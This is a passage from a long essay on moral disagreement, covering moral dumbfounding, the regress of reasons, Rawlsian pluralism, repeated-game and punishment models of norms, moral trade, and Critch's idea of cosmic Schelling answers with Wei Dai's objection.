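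The gap between Ned and Oscar is only 16 percentage points, so many people must have judged the two alike. For those who judged them differently, failing to state the principle may not matter much. English speakers know that "big red ball" sounds right and "red big ball" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that some of these moral patterns appear in early childhood, when hardly any child could have learned them as explicit principles.

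There may also be no hidden moral principle. Cushman and Young (2011) give evidence that these distinctions affect moral judgement through people's ordinary ideas about causes and intentions. For example, most people think that someone who poisons a cup causes the death more than someone who watches the victim drink. If this account is right, a person who explains her verdict by saying "he caused it" has described her reasoning quite well, even if a philosopher would want a fuller explanation.

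### Julie and Mark

The best-known example of people failing to justify a moral judgment involves a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex while on holiday together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, never do it again and keep it secret. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told this story to students and asked whether what the siblings did was all right. An interviewer answered each objection, for example by pointing to the contraception if a student mentioned birth defects. Haidt and his colleagues reported that many students ran out of objections but still thought it was wrong, a state they called moral dumbfounding.

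According to Stanley (2019), 20% of the participants said at the start that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and 32% said so at the end. The arguments seem to have persuaded some people, but about two-thirds still disapproved after failing to justify their view. The study became famous although the researchers never published it, as the online teaching notes *Moral Dumbfounding* point out.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the students did have reasons for disapproving. Many people don't believe that the siblings could be sure of avoiding harm, whatever the story stipulates. A student who expects the secret to damage the family for years has an ordinary reason to disapprove, and the interviewer can't remove it by insisting that all went well. Others think that incest is wrong in itself, which Royzman and colleagues also count as a reason. After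 the researchers excluded everyone with either kind of reason, 14 people remained. Only three of them disapproved, and only one did so in the stubborn and puzzled way that Haidt had described.

Later experiments have partly supported Haidt. Cillian McHugh and colleagues found that some people admit they have no reason for condemning Julie and Mark but still condemn them. In 2023, they reported that people gave fewer reasons when they also had to hold something else in memory. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than the original study suggested.

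Part of the dispute is over what should count as a reason. Haidt treated "it's just wrong" as a sign that the student had run out of reasons, while Royzman treats "incest is wrong" as a reason. If Royzman is right and a student holds this as a first principle, she has nothing further to say and will look just as helpless as the students Haidt described.

### The question that always comes back

A woman who gives money to a hospital can explain that it heals the sick and that sickness causes suffering. If someone asks why suffering is bad, she can give another reason, but they can question that too. Her reasons can go on for ever, return to one she has already used, or stop at something she assumes. Philosophers call this the regress problem and usually trace it to the ancient sceptic Agrippa.

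No other outcome is possible. Imagine that she writes down all her principles, draws an arrow from each one to whatever supports it, and follows the arrows from any starting point. If the list is finite, she must eventually reach a principle with no arrow leading from it or return to one she has already passed. If the list is infinite, she may never do either, and so never finish. Even if she draws several arrows from each principle, every path still has one of these three outcomes.

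The argument applies however she came to have her principles. It would apply equally to a being that came into existence fully formed, or to one that reasoned a million times faster than she does, since that being would still reach its assumptions, only sooner. Even logic has this problem. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, stating that the conclusion follows from them. The tortoise then asks for a further premise, stating that the conclusion follows from all of those, and so on without end. Any reasoner has to draw some conclusions without first proving that it is entitled to.

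Philosophers have defended each of the three outcomes. Some, such as Sidgwick, hold that a few principles are self-evident and need no support. Others think that beliefs can support one another if they fit together well, and that circular reasoning is suspect only when the circle is small. Peter Klein defends an endless chain of reasons, provided the person can always supply the next one, though it is hard to imagine a chain of a thousand reasons against cruelty. Korsgaard tries to end the chain at something that nobody who acts can reject.

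If one of these solutions works, it works for any being able to use it, and if none does, every reasoner's principles are equally ungrounded. The consistent Caligula can use some of them too. His values fit together, and he may find it self-evident that torture is worth pursuing. So it is true that evolved beings can't prove their first principles to someone who keeps asking why, but this isn't because they evolved. (Whether evolution gave them biased starting points is a separate worry, which Street's Darwinian dilemma raises.)

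### What giving reasons might be for

Natural selection might, however, help to explain why people misreport the causes of their actions. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, and Dan Sperber, an anthropologist, argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for use in arguments. Checking a speaker's reasons helps listeners learn from others without being easily deceived, and having reasons to offer helps speakers convince them. On this theory, people should be good at finding support for their own side and rather lazy about testing it, but more careful with other people's arguments.

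Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the researchers who had swapped the photographs. In their 2016 study, people solved some reasoning problems and explained their answers. They later saw what looked like other participants' answers and explanations, but one of them was secretly their own. Among those who didn't recognise it, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was bad. They were better critics of an argument when they thought it came from somebody else than when they were giving it themselves.

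Mercier and Sperber also point to a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which ones one must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone got this right, compared with 75% of small groups. Once one member sees why the 7 matters, the others can check the reasoning.

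Moral arguments rarely allow a check of this kind. Ruth can't turn over a card to show Omar how much foreigners count. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that people who already lean the same way often become more extreme when they discuss an issue. Their theory gives some reason to expect that arguing with opponents will expose bad arguments, but much less reason to expect that it will produce agreement about first principles.

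Critics object that reasoning also helps people when they are alone, for instance in planning a journey or working out why a trap keeps failing, so selection could have favoured it even if people never argued. That seems plausible, and both explanations could be true. The Swedish survey fits Mercier and Sperber's theory quite well, because its participants were good at defending a position but slow to notice that it wasn't their own. Hall and colleagues mention the connection.

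Cushman, who ran the experiments on unstated principles, argues in "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020) that inventing a reason after acting can be useful to the person who does it. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or custom, and these may contain information that nobody has put into words. Someone who works out which belief or desire would have made her act sensible, and then adopts it, can use some of that information in later decisions.

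Suppose a woman never fishes in a certain bay in spring because nobody in her village does. When a visitor asks why, she says that the currents are dangerous at that time of year. She has made this up, but the custom may have lasted because people who ignored it drowned. If she believes her own explanation, she will also keep her children from swimming there, which the custom didn't tell her to do. But the custom may instead have lasted because it let the fish breed. In that case her belief is false, and she keeps her children from swimming when it would be harmless.

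The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn replied that people rationalise largely to protect a flattering view of themselves, and that this makes it irrational even when it is useful. For example, a man who snaps at his children and then decides they needed discipline has not discovered any inherited wisdom in his behaviour. The philosopher Neil Levy objected that people often don't need to attribute such beliefs to themselves to plan. He thinks the main benefit comes from sharing them with others, which helps groups cooperate and pass on what they have learned. That would bring rationalisation closer to Mercier and Sperber's account.

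Even if Cushman is right, a custom can last without being good. Southern honour may contain information about how to protect cattle where there are no police. A southerner who explains his anger by saying that an insult damages a man's worth may be turning that information into a moral belief, but the custom's usefulness two centuries ago doesn't make that belief true.

Whether people are poor at giving reasons therefore depends on the standard. A barrister who leaves out the evidence against her client may be an excellent barrister, though she would make a bad witness. If people's explanations are supposed to record what caused their acts, they are unreliable, particularly when the cause was slight and the choice didn't matter much, but in many cases they are still better than an outsider's guess. If the standard is a proof that would satisfy any questioner, everybody fails. None of these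 experiments compared humans with reasoners that hadn't evolved, so they can't show that evolution made humans worse at giving reasons than they might have been.

### Hidden agreement and hidden disagreement

Unreliable explanations make it harder to find out who disagrees with whom. Suppose Miriam and Paul both think that Ned must not divert the train. Miriam says that God forbids killing, and Paul says that people would stop trusting the railways. They could conclude from these explanations that they hold different moral principles. But perhaps both would allow Oscar to divert his train, even though this would kill a man and might reduce trust just as much. Their judgements would then follow the same principle about using people as a means, which neither of them has mentioned.

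People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and think they share a value when they don't. Omar and his friend Daniel both say they oppose foreign aid because officials steal it. When an audit finds no theft, Daniel changes his mind but Omar doesn't. Daniel cared about foreigners and thought the money wasn't reaching them, while Omar gives their interests almost no weight. Until the audit, neither man had any reason to notice the difference.

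Researchers can avoid some of this by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether people's verdicts change, as they did with Ned and Oscar, instead of relying on the principles people state. Forecasts of which norms people will follow shouldn't rely on stated principles either. But changing the facts works only if people accept them. Someone who doesn't believe that Julie and Mark are safe from harm is judging a different story from the one the researcher wrote.

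Bad explanations may also create disagreements. Suppose Omar first opposed aid because he was in a bad mood when he read about it. When asked why, he said that a government holds taxes in trust for its own citizens, and he chose this reason because it sounded respectable. If Cushman is right that people often adopt the beliefs and desires they invent to explain their actions, Omar may come to believe this principle and judge other people by it. Learning about the bad mood might not change his mind, because by then his opposition would no longer depend on it.

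## Can a society last when its members differ on first principles?

The Shakers, a Christian sect that reached America in 1774, believed that nobody should have sex, even within marriage. Most other Americans disagreed. In the middle of the nineteenth century there were several thousand Shakers, but their only new members were converts and the orphans they took in. Today a handful are left, in Maine, so the disagreement has almost ended without either side persuading the other.

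A disagreement lasts only as long as there are people on both sides of it. If they live in one society, something has to keep them from destroying or expelling each other, and it must not also make them all think alike.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a free society could stay just and stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. He thought these disagreements would persist because of the "burdens of judgement", the ordinary difficulties of judging well. Evidence on hard questions is complicated and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently, as Ruth and Omar do. Moral concepts are vague in borderline cases, and how people apply them depends on their whole experience of life, which is very different for a nurse and a soldier. And no society has room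 for every worthwhile way of life, so people have to choose between real goods.

Rawls concluded that free institutions will always produce a variety of views that reasonable people can hold, which he called reasonable pluralism. He thought a state could keep everyone to one outlook only by oppression, and gave the Inquisition as an example. But his prediction is about people with limited time and evidence. Full information would remove some causes of their disagreement, so reasonable pluralism doesn't show that any particular disagreement is fundamental.

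Rawls distinguished two ways a divided society can hold together. In a modus vivendi, or truce, each side keeps the peace because it can't win without unacceptable losses. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the same political arrangements for its own moral reasons, and would go on supporting them if it became strong enough to impose its views. French Protestants had something closer to a truce. Under Henry IV they kept garrisons in dozens of towns, but they lost these strongholds after a royal army took La Rochelle in 1628, so they couldn't resist when Louis XIV revoked their rights.

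One objection is that an overlapping consensus requires everyone to care about fairness. Rawls called people "reasonable" if they will propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them when others do. The consistent Caligula is rational but not reasonable, and Rawls thought a society had to keep doctrines that reject basic freedoms in check, "like war and disease". His citizens would then share a basic principle after all, and the consensus would leave out the people who disagree most deeply.

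Rawls could reply that fairness needn't be anybody's *first* principle. A Catholic may support equal rights because God gave every person dignity, and a utilitarian because equal rights make people happier. They derive the same value from different first principles. This reply shows how a society could be stable without agreement on first principles. Its weakness is that derived values depend on facts. A utilitarian who became convinced that suppressing a small sect would increase total happiness would have a reason to give up on fairness. Rawls hoped that people who had long lived under fair institutions would become attached to them, and would adjust their other views rather than abandon those institutions.

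The burdens of judgement also apply to fairness. Ruth and Omar may both want fair terms but disagree about whether a government that ignores foreigners is fair. Rawls later accepted that reasonable citizens would support several conceptions of justice, which makes the consensus easier to reach but leaves them more to argue about.

### Keeping the peace with people one dislikes

Even a truce may last longer than the French example suggests, because people who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their word. Suppose a town has two religious communities, and each would like to disrupt the other's yearly festival. Each side's payoff, measured by whatever it cares about, is:

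| | Other side holds back | Other side disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Own side holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Own side disrupts | 5 | 1 |

If they face this choice only once, each side does better by disrupting, whatever the other does. Both therefore disrupt and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the choice comes round every year. Each side holds back until the other disrupts a festival, then disrupts every festival from then on. Let *d* be the weight of next year relative to this year. Keeping the peace is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which requires *d* ≥ 1/2. Breaking the peace gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so next year has to count at least half as much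 as this one for peace to be as good.

*d* is each side's patience multiplied by the chance that the relationship will continue. If each side values next year 90% as much as this year and there is an 80% chance that both communities will still be in town, *d* is 0.72 and the peace holds. If that chance drops to 50% because one side expects to drive the other out, *d* is 0.45 and the peace fails. News about the communities' relative sizes can therefore be dangerous. Lebanon divides political offices among its religious communities, and it hasn't held an official census since 1932.

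Neither community has to share or even respect the other's values, but each must prefer mutual peace to mutual disruption. A payoff of 3 could represent souls saved for one side and quiet evenings for the other. A community that believed God would destroy the town for tolerating a false festival would rate peace below 1, so it would not keep the peace however patient it was.

Permanent retaliation is also a harsh policy. If there is a 1% chance each year that one side breaks the peace by accident, or seems to have broken it, the arrangement has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Communities that accept apologies, or retaliate for a year and then stop, should do better.

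Repetition makes peace possible, but peace is not the only stable outcome. If both communities always disrupt, neither gains by stopping alone, so endless conflict is also stable. An unfair peace can be stable too. Suppose the larger community disrupts the smaller one's festival every second year, and the smaller community never retaliates. The larger averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and the smaller (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The smaller community would get only 1 from open conflict, so it will accept the arrangement if it values next year's payoff at least 0.85 as much as this year's.

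The general result is the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any possible combination of average payoffs can be stable, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the festival game, that lowest payoff is 1.

### How punishment can hold almost any norm in place

Two communities can watch each other, but a large group also has to deal with individuals who break its rules. *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), notes that people seem to punish those who don't cooperate even when they will never meet them again. But punishing takes time and makes enemies. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe, punishing cheats benefits the whole group, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others get the same benefit without these drawbacks. If punishers then become rare, cheating becomes advantageous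 again.

One solution is to punish the people who won't punish. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled this and found that it can sustain even a rule that helps nobody. Suppose a village of 50 people expects everyone to wear a heavy hat, which benefits no one and makes the wearer lose 2 units of comfort a year. If 40 neighbours each fine a bareheaded man 0.25 units, he loses 10 by refusing. A neighbour who declines to fine him also loses 10. Everybody therefore wears the hat and is ready to fine, and since hardly anyone refuses, they lose almost nothing by fining. The same arithmetic would support a rule requiring people to share their food or one forbidding it.

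If this is right, a norm's survival is poor evidence that it does any good, or that people would choose it on reflection. It also suggests that societies in similar circumstances could settle on different norms. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, report that populations with the same environment and technology often do have quite different institutions. They think a likely reason is that many arrangements are stable and historical accidents decide which one a society adopts.

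But the model needs people to punish neighbours who behave well except that they don't punish others, and *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this a questionable assumption about real humans. People do sometimes punish non-punishers. In 1693, the Anabaptist leader Jakob Ammann insisted that church members shun anyone the church had expelled, at meals as well as at worship. When other ministers refused, he expelled them too. The church split in two instead of settling on one stable norm, and his followers became known as the Amish.

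A wider doubt is how much ordinary people punish each other at all. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but argues that studies of real communities don't support the claim that it sustains cooperation there. In large societies, courts and officials do much of the punishing.

Shared institutions can help people who disagree about first principles cooperate. Ruth and Omar might each help only people they consider good. If Omar helps a man whom Ruth thinks nobody should help, she may think worse of Omar. A court or a credit record gives them one verdict they can both act on. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* compares people who rely on their own judgements of others with people who trust a public institution's judgements. In its models, trust in the institution can spread from person to person, depending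 on the institution's size and how much bad behaviour it tolerates.

People's concern for their reputation in a smaller group can undermine cooperation in the larger one. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) found this under a range of realistic conditions in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, which extended earlier models to people who belong to several groups at once. For instance, a shopkeeper who refuses to serve members of the other religion may gain more respect in her own church than she loses in the town.

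### Trading across a moral disagreement

People who disagree can do better than leave each other alone. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes trades that are possible because the parties have different moral views. In its example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but doesn't think animals matter. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they think is worth much more, and neither has to change their mind.

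Even direct opponents can trade. Say Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. To Rebecca, the two campaign donations together would have the same effect as $500 for her side, while the trade would send $2,000 to Oxfam. She should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

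Ruth and Omar could do something similar. Suppose aid again does ten times as much good abroad as at home. If the aid passes, Ruth, who gives foreigners a weight of 0.5, gains 5 − 1 = 4, and Omar, who gives them 0.05, loses 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose Omar also wants a clinic in his town that he values at 2, and Ruth considers it a waste and values it at −1. If they both vote for both measures, Ruth gains 3 overall and Omar gains 1.5. Omar would still gain 1 if he gave foreigners no weight at all, so a fundamental disagreement needn't prevent such a trade.

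Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating bacon when she is out. They can check on each other from time to time and call off the deal if someone cheats, which makes it a repeated prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two communities. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and no contract can settle that, since Paul himself may not know.

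A person's first principles also affect how easy they are to trade with. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong makes a reliable partner. Ord points out that most consequentialists would think it wrong to keep their side of a bargain if they could do more good by breaking it and nobody would ever find out.

### Goods that everyone values a little

The possible gains are much larger with many people. In a scenario from Forethought's paper on moral public goods, a million people in the distant future each own a galaxy. Each can spend it on a private project, such as simulating copies of themselves, or on something everybody values, such as new civilisations of happy people. Each person values their private project 1,000 times as much as the shared one for the same resources.

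If everyone works alone, each person gets a private good worth 1. If they all fund the shared project, it receives a million galaxies, and each person values it at 1/1,000 per galaxy, for a total of 1,000. This gain depends on the size of the group. With 1,000 people they would only break even, and with 500 each would get 0.5, less than they would get alone.

Everyone is still tempted to let the others contribute. Someone who keeps his galaxy for himself while the other 999,999 contribute theirs gets 1 + 999.999, slightly more than the 1,000 he would get by contributing. If everyone reasons this way, each ends up with only 1. Retaliation is a clumsy remedy, because people can't withhold the shared good from one cheat without withholding it from everyone.

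Forethought looked for a voluntary solution and didn't find a good one. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't have to pay. People might also alter their values so that they no longer care about the shared project and nobody can expect them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours a government that taxes everyone and spends the money on goods people vote for, with power spread widely enough that no small group can keep the resources for its private projects.

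Shared goods may also unite people in separate camps rather than in one society. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone. Pooling his money with a billion compatriots is worth 100 to him (100 × 1), while pooling it with 10 billion people around the world is worth 10, so he would choose his compatriots. Omar counts good done at home as 20 times as valuable as good done abroad, so in a country of a billion he would also choose his compatriots, by 20 to 10. Ruth counts it as only twice as valuable and would choose the world, by 10 to 2.

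All this assumes that people spend more on a cause when their money goes further. Forethought admits that they often don't. Many people seem to set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes, however much good the money does, and coordination would change very little for them.

### When bargaining fails

Two branches of one religion may find it harder to compromise than a church and a hiking club, because they may have less to offer each other. Forethought compares Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but serve different gods, with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common, but each wants worship to honour only their own god, so no act of worship can satisfy both. Either of them could more easily strike a deal with Claudia.

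The gains from trade are also limited when two people want as much as possible of different things. Suppose one wants freedom and the other pleasure, and each controls a galaxy. If they could design societies that were nearly perfect by both standards, each would get the value of two galaxies instead of one. They could gain no more than that, and such designs may not exist.

Unequal power can remove the stronger side's reason to bargain. A ruler who controls everything has no need to bargain with people who disagree with him, and a majority that can win a vote is in much the same position. Suppose most citizens mildly dislike ritual slaughter and ban it, although observant Jews and Muslims would have given up a lot to keep it. Both sides might have preferred a deal, but the majority could pass the ban without negotiating.

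Others may refuse on principle. Someone who regards abortion as murder may not accept even one more abortion in return for better prenatal care, though she believes the bargain would save lives overall. Skitka and colleagues found that people with strong moral convictions compromise less, which suggests that this attitude is fairly common.

Threats are a more serious problem, because they use a person's values against them. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he pays her. Whether he pays or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whereas an honest trade would leave him better off for having met her. Forethought thinks that, on views that count bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

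The line between an offer and a threat isn't always clear. Ord considers someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks people would stop making such offers if they came to believe they did more harm than good. This seems right for a single vegetarian deciding whether to pay, but less reassuring about Alice, who can make her threat without waiting for an offer.

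### What wears differences away

Divided societies that keep the peace may still lose their divisions. Sometimes one side forces the other to change. Forethought mentions religious conversion by conquest, Britain's pressure on other countries to give up the slave trade, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. People may well approve of some of these changes, but none of them happened because everybody thought the matter through.

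A view can also become the majority view because its holders have more children. If a group starts at 10% of the population and doubles every generation while the rest of the population stays the same size, it will make up 78% after five generations without persuading anybody.

Intermarriage can work even faster. Suppose a fifth of a town belongs to a minority faith and people marry without regard to religion. Both partners will belong to the minority in only 4% of couples (0.2 × 0.2). If all the mixed couples raise their children in the majority faith, the minority shrinks from 20% to 4% in one generation and to less than 0.2% in the next. If the mixed couples' children divide evenly between the two faiths, the minority stays at 20%. A minority that has survived centuries of hostility could therefore disappear soon after its neighbours become friendly, which is one reason many religious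 groups discourage marrying out.

People also move towards the views of those around them, but this doesn't have to end in agreement. In a model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, people listen only to those whose opinions are fairly close to their own. Suppose six citizens give foreigners' interests weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.55. Every year, each citizen moves to the average of all the weights within 0.15 of their own, including their own.

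At first, the two people in the middle listen to each other, but each also listens to two people further out, who pull them apart. After one year, they are at about 0.21 and 0.44 and no longer listen to each other. After two years, three people are at 0.17 and three are at 0.48, and nobody moves again. If aid did four times as much good abroad as at home, one camp would now vote against it and the other for it.

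The camps are quite hard to reunite. If two moderates with weights of 0.27 and 0.38 moved in, each would join the nearer camp within a few years. But if all six citizens had listened from the start to anyone whose weight was within 0.30 of their own, they would have agreed on 0.325 after two years. So conformity can preserve a disagreement or end it, depending on how different a view people are willing to listen to. Jackson and Medvedev found divergence worldwide but growing similarity between neighbouring countries, which fits this pattern, though income may explain it just as well.

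The model leaves out a good deal. People don't usually average their principles, and sometimes an argument from the other side changes their minds. Someone who holds a principle as a matter of conscience may not move at all, and then the people who listen to him will drift towards his view.

Finally, people who can't agree can separate. Both views then survive, but no longer within a single society, or at least not within a single church. The Amish have kept apart for more than three centuries, partly by marrying only within the church. They now number about 400,000, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years because they have large families and most of their children choose to join.

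## Which norms could be predicted for minds with different first principles?

The Amish disagree with most of their neighbours about cars, schooling and military service, but an Amish farmer and a stranger who buys his horse both think the stranger should pay. Their agreement isn't very surprising, since they have the same kind of body and mind, live under the same courts and read much the same Bible. It is harder to predict which norms, if any, would hold among beings with separate histories and no shared first principles.

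Nobody has met such beings, so every answer is partly guesswork. Critch offers a detailed one in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, but it concerns the answers other civilisations would give if they were trying to match each other's, not what they value.

### Meeting in Paris

Critch begins with two versions of the meeting in Paris. In the first, a visitor has lost her phone. She doesn't know whether her friend has sent her directions, or whether he thinks she has received them. In the second, every phone in Paris has stopped working, and each of them knows that the other knows it. She should be more confident in her guess about where to meet in the second version, because her friend has to guess too, and he will try to pick the place that she is most likely to guess.

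Critch then adds ten strangers, picked at random from everyone alive, and all twelve people try to go where most of the group will be. He thinks this makes the problem easier. Suppose anyone picked at random has a 60% chance of choosing the Eiffel Tower and a 40% chance of choosing Notre-Dame. If the visitor has to match only her friend, she has a 60% chance of finding him at the tower. If there are 11 other people, the chance that most of them will be there is about 75%. With 101 others, it is about 98%.

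Crossing Paris also takes time. Someone who wants to be 70% sure before setting out would stay in her hotel if she had only one friend to match, but with 11 others she would go. The others can work this out too, so each of them can expect more of the rest to turn up, which makes the walk more likely to succeed. Critch calls this feedback the Schelling participation effect.

The effect needs an initial favourite. If half of all people chose the tower and half chose Notre-Dame, adding more people wouldn't help. The favourite also depends on who is playing. When Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where they would try to meet someone in New York, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. A commenter on Critch's essay thinks a group drawn from the whole world should choose the Empire State Building, because tourists don't know about the booth.

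### The same game with a moral question

Critch generalizes the game. For a population *P* and a question *Q* with a fixed list of answers, *S*(*P*, *Q*) is the question of which answer would be most common if someone asked each member of *P* separately, and it were common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer. For example, "Is Asia big?" is awkward to answer because it isn't clear what to compare Asia with. But a person who has to give the same answer as everyone else will confidently say yes.

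The most ambitious version uses a population *G* that contains the members of every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Critch writes *C*(*Q*) for *S*(*G*, *Q*) and calls it the cosmic Schelling answer. The members of *G* know that they all come from civilisations that survived and grew, even though they don't all know about the Eiffel Tower. Critch thinks this shared knowledge is enough for them to match answers on a few simple moral questions.

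His main example is whether stealing is good or bad. He defines stealing, roughly, as taking resources without permission from someone capable of coordinating with others, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Stable predation doesn't count, so a fox isn't stealing from the rabbits it eats. The argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to argue that stealing is bad. A civilisation can't function unless some of its plans and stores stay as its members left them, so most civilisations, counted by population, would develop some norm against stealing.
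2. It is hard to argue that stealing is good. In a civilisation that openly encouraged it, everyone would have to spend a great deal on guarding what they had, and long projects would fail.
3. Many kinds of reasoner could easily notice this difference.
4. Each of them wants to match the others, expects the others to notice the difference too, and answers accordingly.
5. So "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer.

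Critch thinks the same reasoning gives "bad" for lying and killing, and "good" for honesty, healing and trade that benefits both sides. He suspects the cosmic answer is also "bad" for punishing a man for having a loving sexual relationship with another man. He is less sure of this because the argument would have to mention sex and maleness, which other civilisations may not have, whereas all of them probably know the difference between alive and dead.

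This doesn't mean that all beings think stealing is bad. Critch points out that a single human who thinks stealing is good would refute that claim. The judgements are also pro tanto, so a civilisation could condemn stealing and still allow it in a war or an emergency.

Humans could be wrong about the cosmic answer. Critch imagines a question on which 10% of the population favours "good" and 20% favours "bad", each for a simple reason, while 70% favours "good" for a reason that is very hard to understand. Humans who couldn't follow the difficult reason would probably guess "bad" and might be mistaken.

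Critch also points out that an exact tie is very unlikely, so nearly every question of this kind has an answer, whether or not anyone knows it. But that answer may be of little use for prediction. If 50.1% of the population would say "good", then "good" is the cosmic Schelling answer, but a traveller who knows this has almost no idea what the next civilisation she meets will say.

The definition of stealing is a more serious limitation. It already includes missing permission and upset expectations, so the conclusion could seem built into it. Critch replies that this part of the argument has to be simple for other beings to notice it, and that the interesting part is the reasoning about what others will notice. That's a fair reply, but it leaves most disputes about property unsettled. Two civilisations could agree that stealing is bad and still go to war over an asteroid, each believing that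 the other had stolen it.

Critch also defines good trade narrowly, as exchange that helps each side survive, grow or reproduce. In Ord's example of moral trade, Victoria gives money to the poor so that Paul will stop eating meat, and the trade need not help either of them live longer. Critch's argument therefore doesn't directly show that other civilisations would approve of such a bargain.

### Knowing the answer and ignoring it

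Critch distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and following it. In some communities where he grew up, everyone knew that "premarital sex is bad" was the answer to give on a survey that rewarded matching other people's answers, even though most people there were having premarital sex. He thinks a norm could be the cosmic Schelling answer even if only 1% of the population followed it, provided that the norm's advantages were easy to see and almost nobody followed the opposite norm.

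The consistent Caligula could play this game very well. Because he reasons correctly, he would expect the others to say that torture is bad, and he would say so too. He would still go on torturing people. In Stevenson's terms, he would agree with the other players in belief about the answer but disagree with most of them in attitude towards torture.

Habryka, another forum writer, asks why he should want to behave as the cosmic answers recommend. He suspects that if the players had to choose whether people should follow their own morality or the cosmic answers, they would say "their own". Critch largely agrees. He claims only that the cosmic answers deserve some weight, mainly because nearly anyone with goals can gain from partners, and beings who follow simple, widely recognised norms are easier to work with. That is a good reason for most beings, but not for one so powerful that it has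 no use for partners.

Critch also thinks the cosmic answers would leave room for local notions of good. A civilisation that allows them runs many experiments at once and may discover ways of living it would otherwise have missed. So he expects the players to say that it is bad for one civilisation to force its values on another. If he is right, anyone who predicts shared norms should also predict lasting variety in values. This tolerance easily covers Ruth's Sundays at the opera, but it is less help with the man who wants the opera house closed, because his notion of good is about how other people live.

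### Stealing from outsiders

One commenter objects that Critch conflates two questions. A civilisation that raids its neighbours might find it natural to say that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. European states similarly punished thieves at home for centuries while licensing privateers to seize enemy merchant ships in wartime, and the main powers did not agree to end privateering until 1856.

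Critch agrees that it is useful to ask about theft from insiders and theft from outsiders separately, but he expects the answer for outsiders to be "bad" as well. Two tribes belong to a larger group, and that group will do better if they trade than if they rob each other. He calls such a norm scale-invariant because it helps people in one tribe, tribes in one region, and civilisations in one galaxy. He concedes that if the players had to say which kind of theft was less bad, they might choose theft from outsiders.

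The commenter answered that larger scales differ from smaller ones, for instance because it is harder to enforce laws between nations than between neighbours. This seems right, and it weakens Critch's prediction. Two communities that meet at yearly festivals have much more reason to keep the peace than two civilisations that expect to meet once in a million years. Selection between groups may also be weak at the largest scale, since there may be only a few civilisations within reach of each other and they may never have competed.

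### Would every civilisation have the idea of stealing?

Wei Dai's objection begins with the AI agents that write code for him. When one goes wrong, he shuts it down and takes back its resources, which he describes using "kill" and "steal" in quotation marks. He then imagines a civilisation that works the same way, with countless agents serving the aims of one central superintelligence. It has taken over its planet by conquest, or by mergers under threat of conquest. Its members might think stealing is good because asking for permission wastes resources, or they might never think about stealing at all.

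Wei Dai concludes that stealing is a moral issue for humans partly because they can't avoid having different values, and partly because a human thief can't create loyal new agents to make full use of what he takes. Other civilisations may have neither limitation.

Critch replied that he chose stealing because of his work on a mathematical description of agents, not because humans care about it. He had noticed that wherever an agent lasts, there is some tendency to respect the boundary between it and its surroundings, and "stealing" was the nearest English word for taking things out across that boundary. He also said that having all beings try to answer the same question is only a rule of the imagined game, so his argument doesn't assume that real beings do this.

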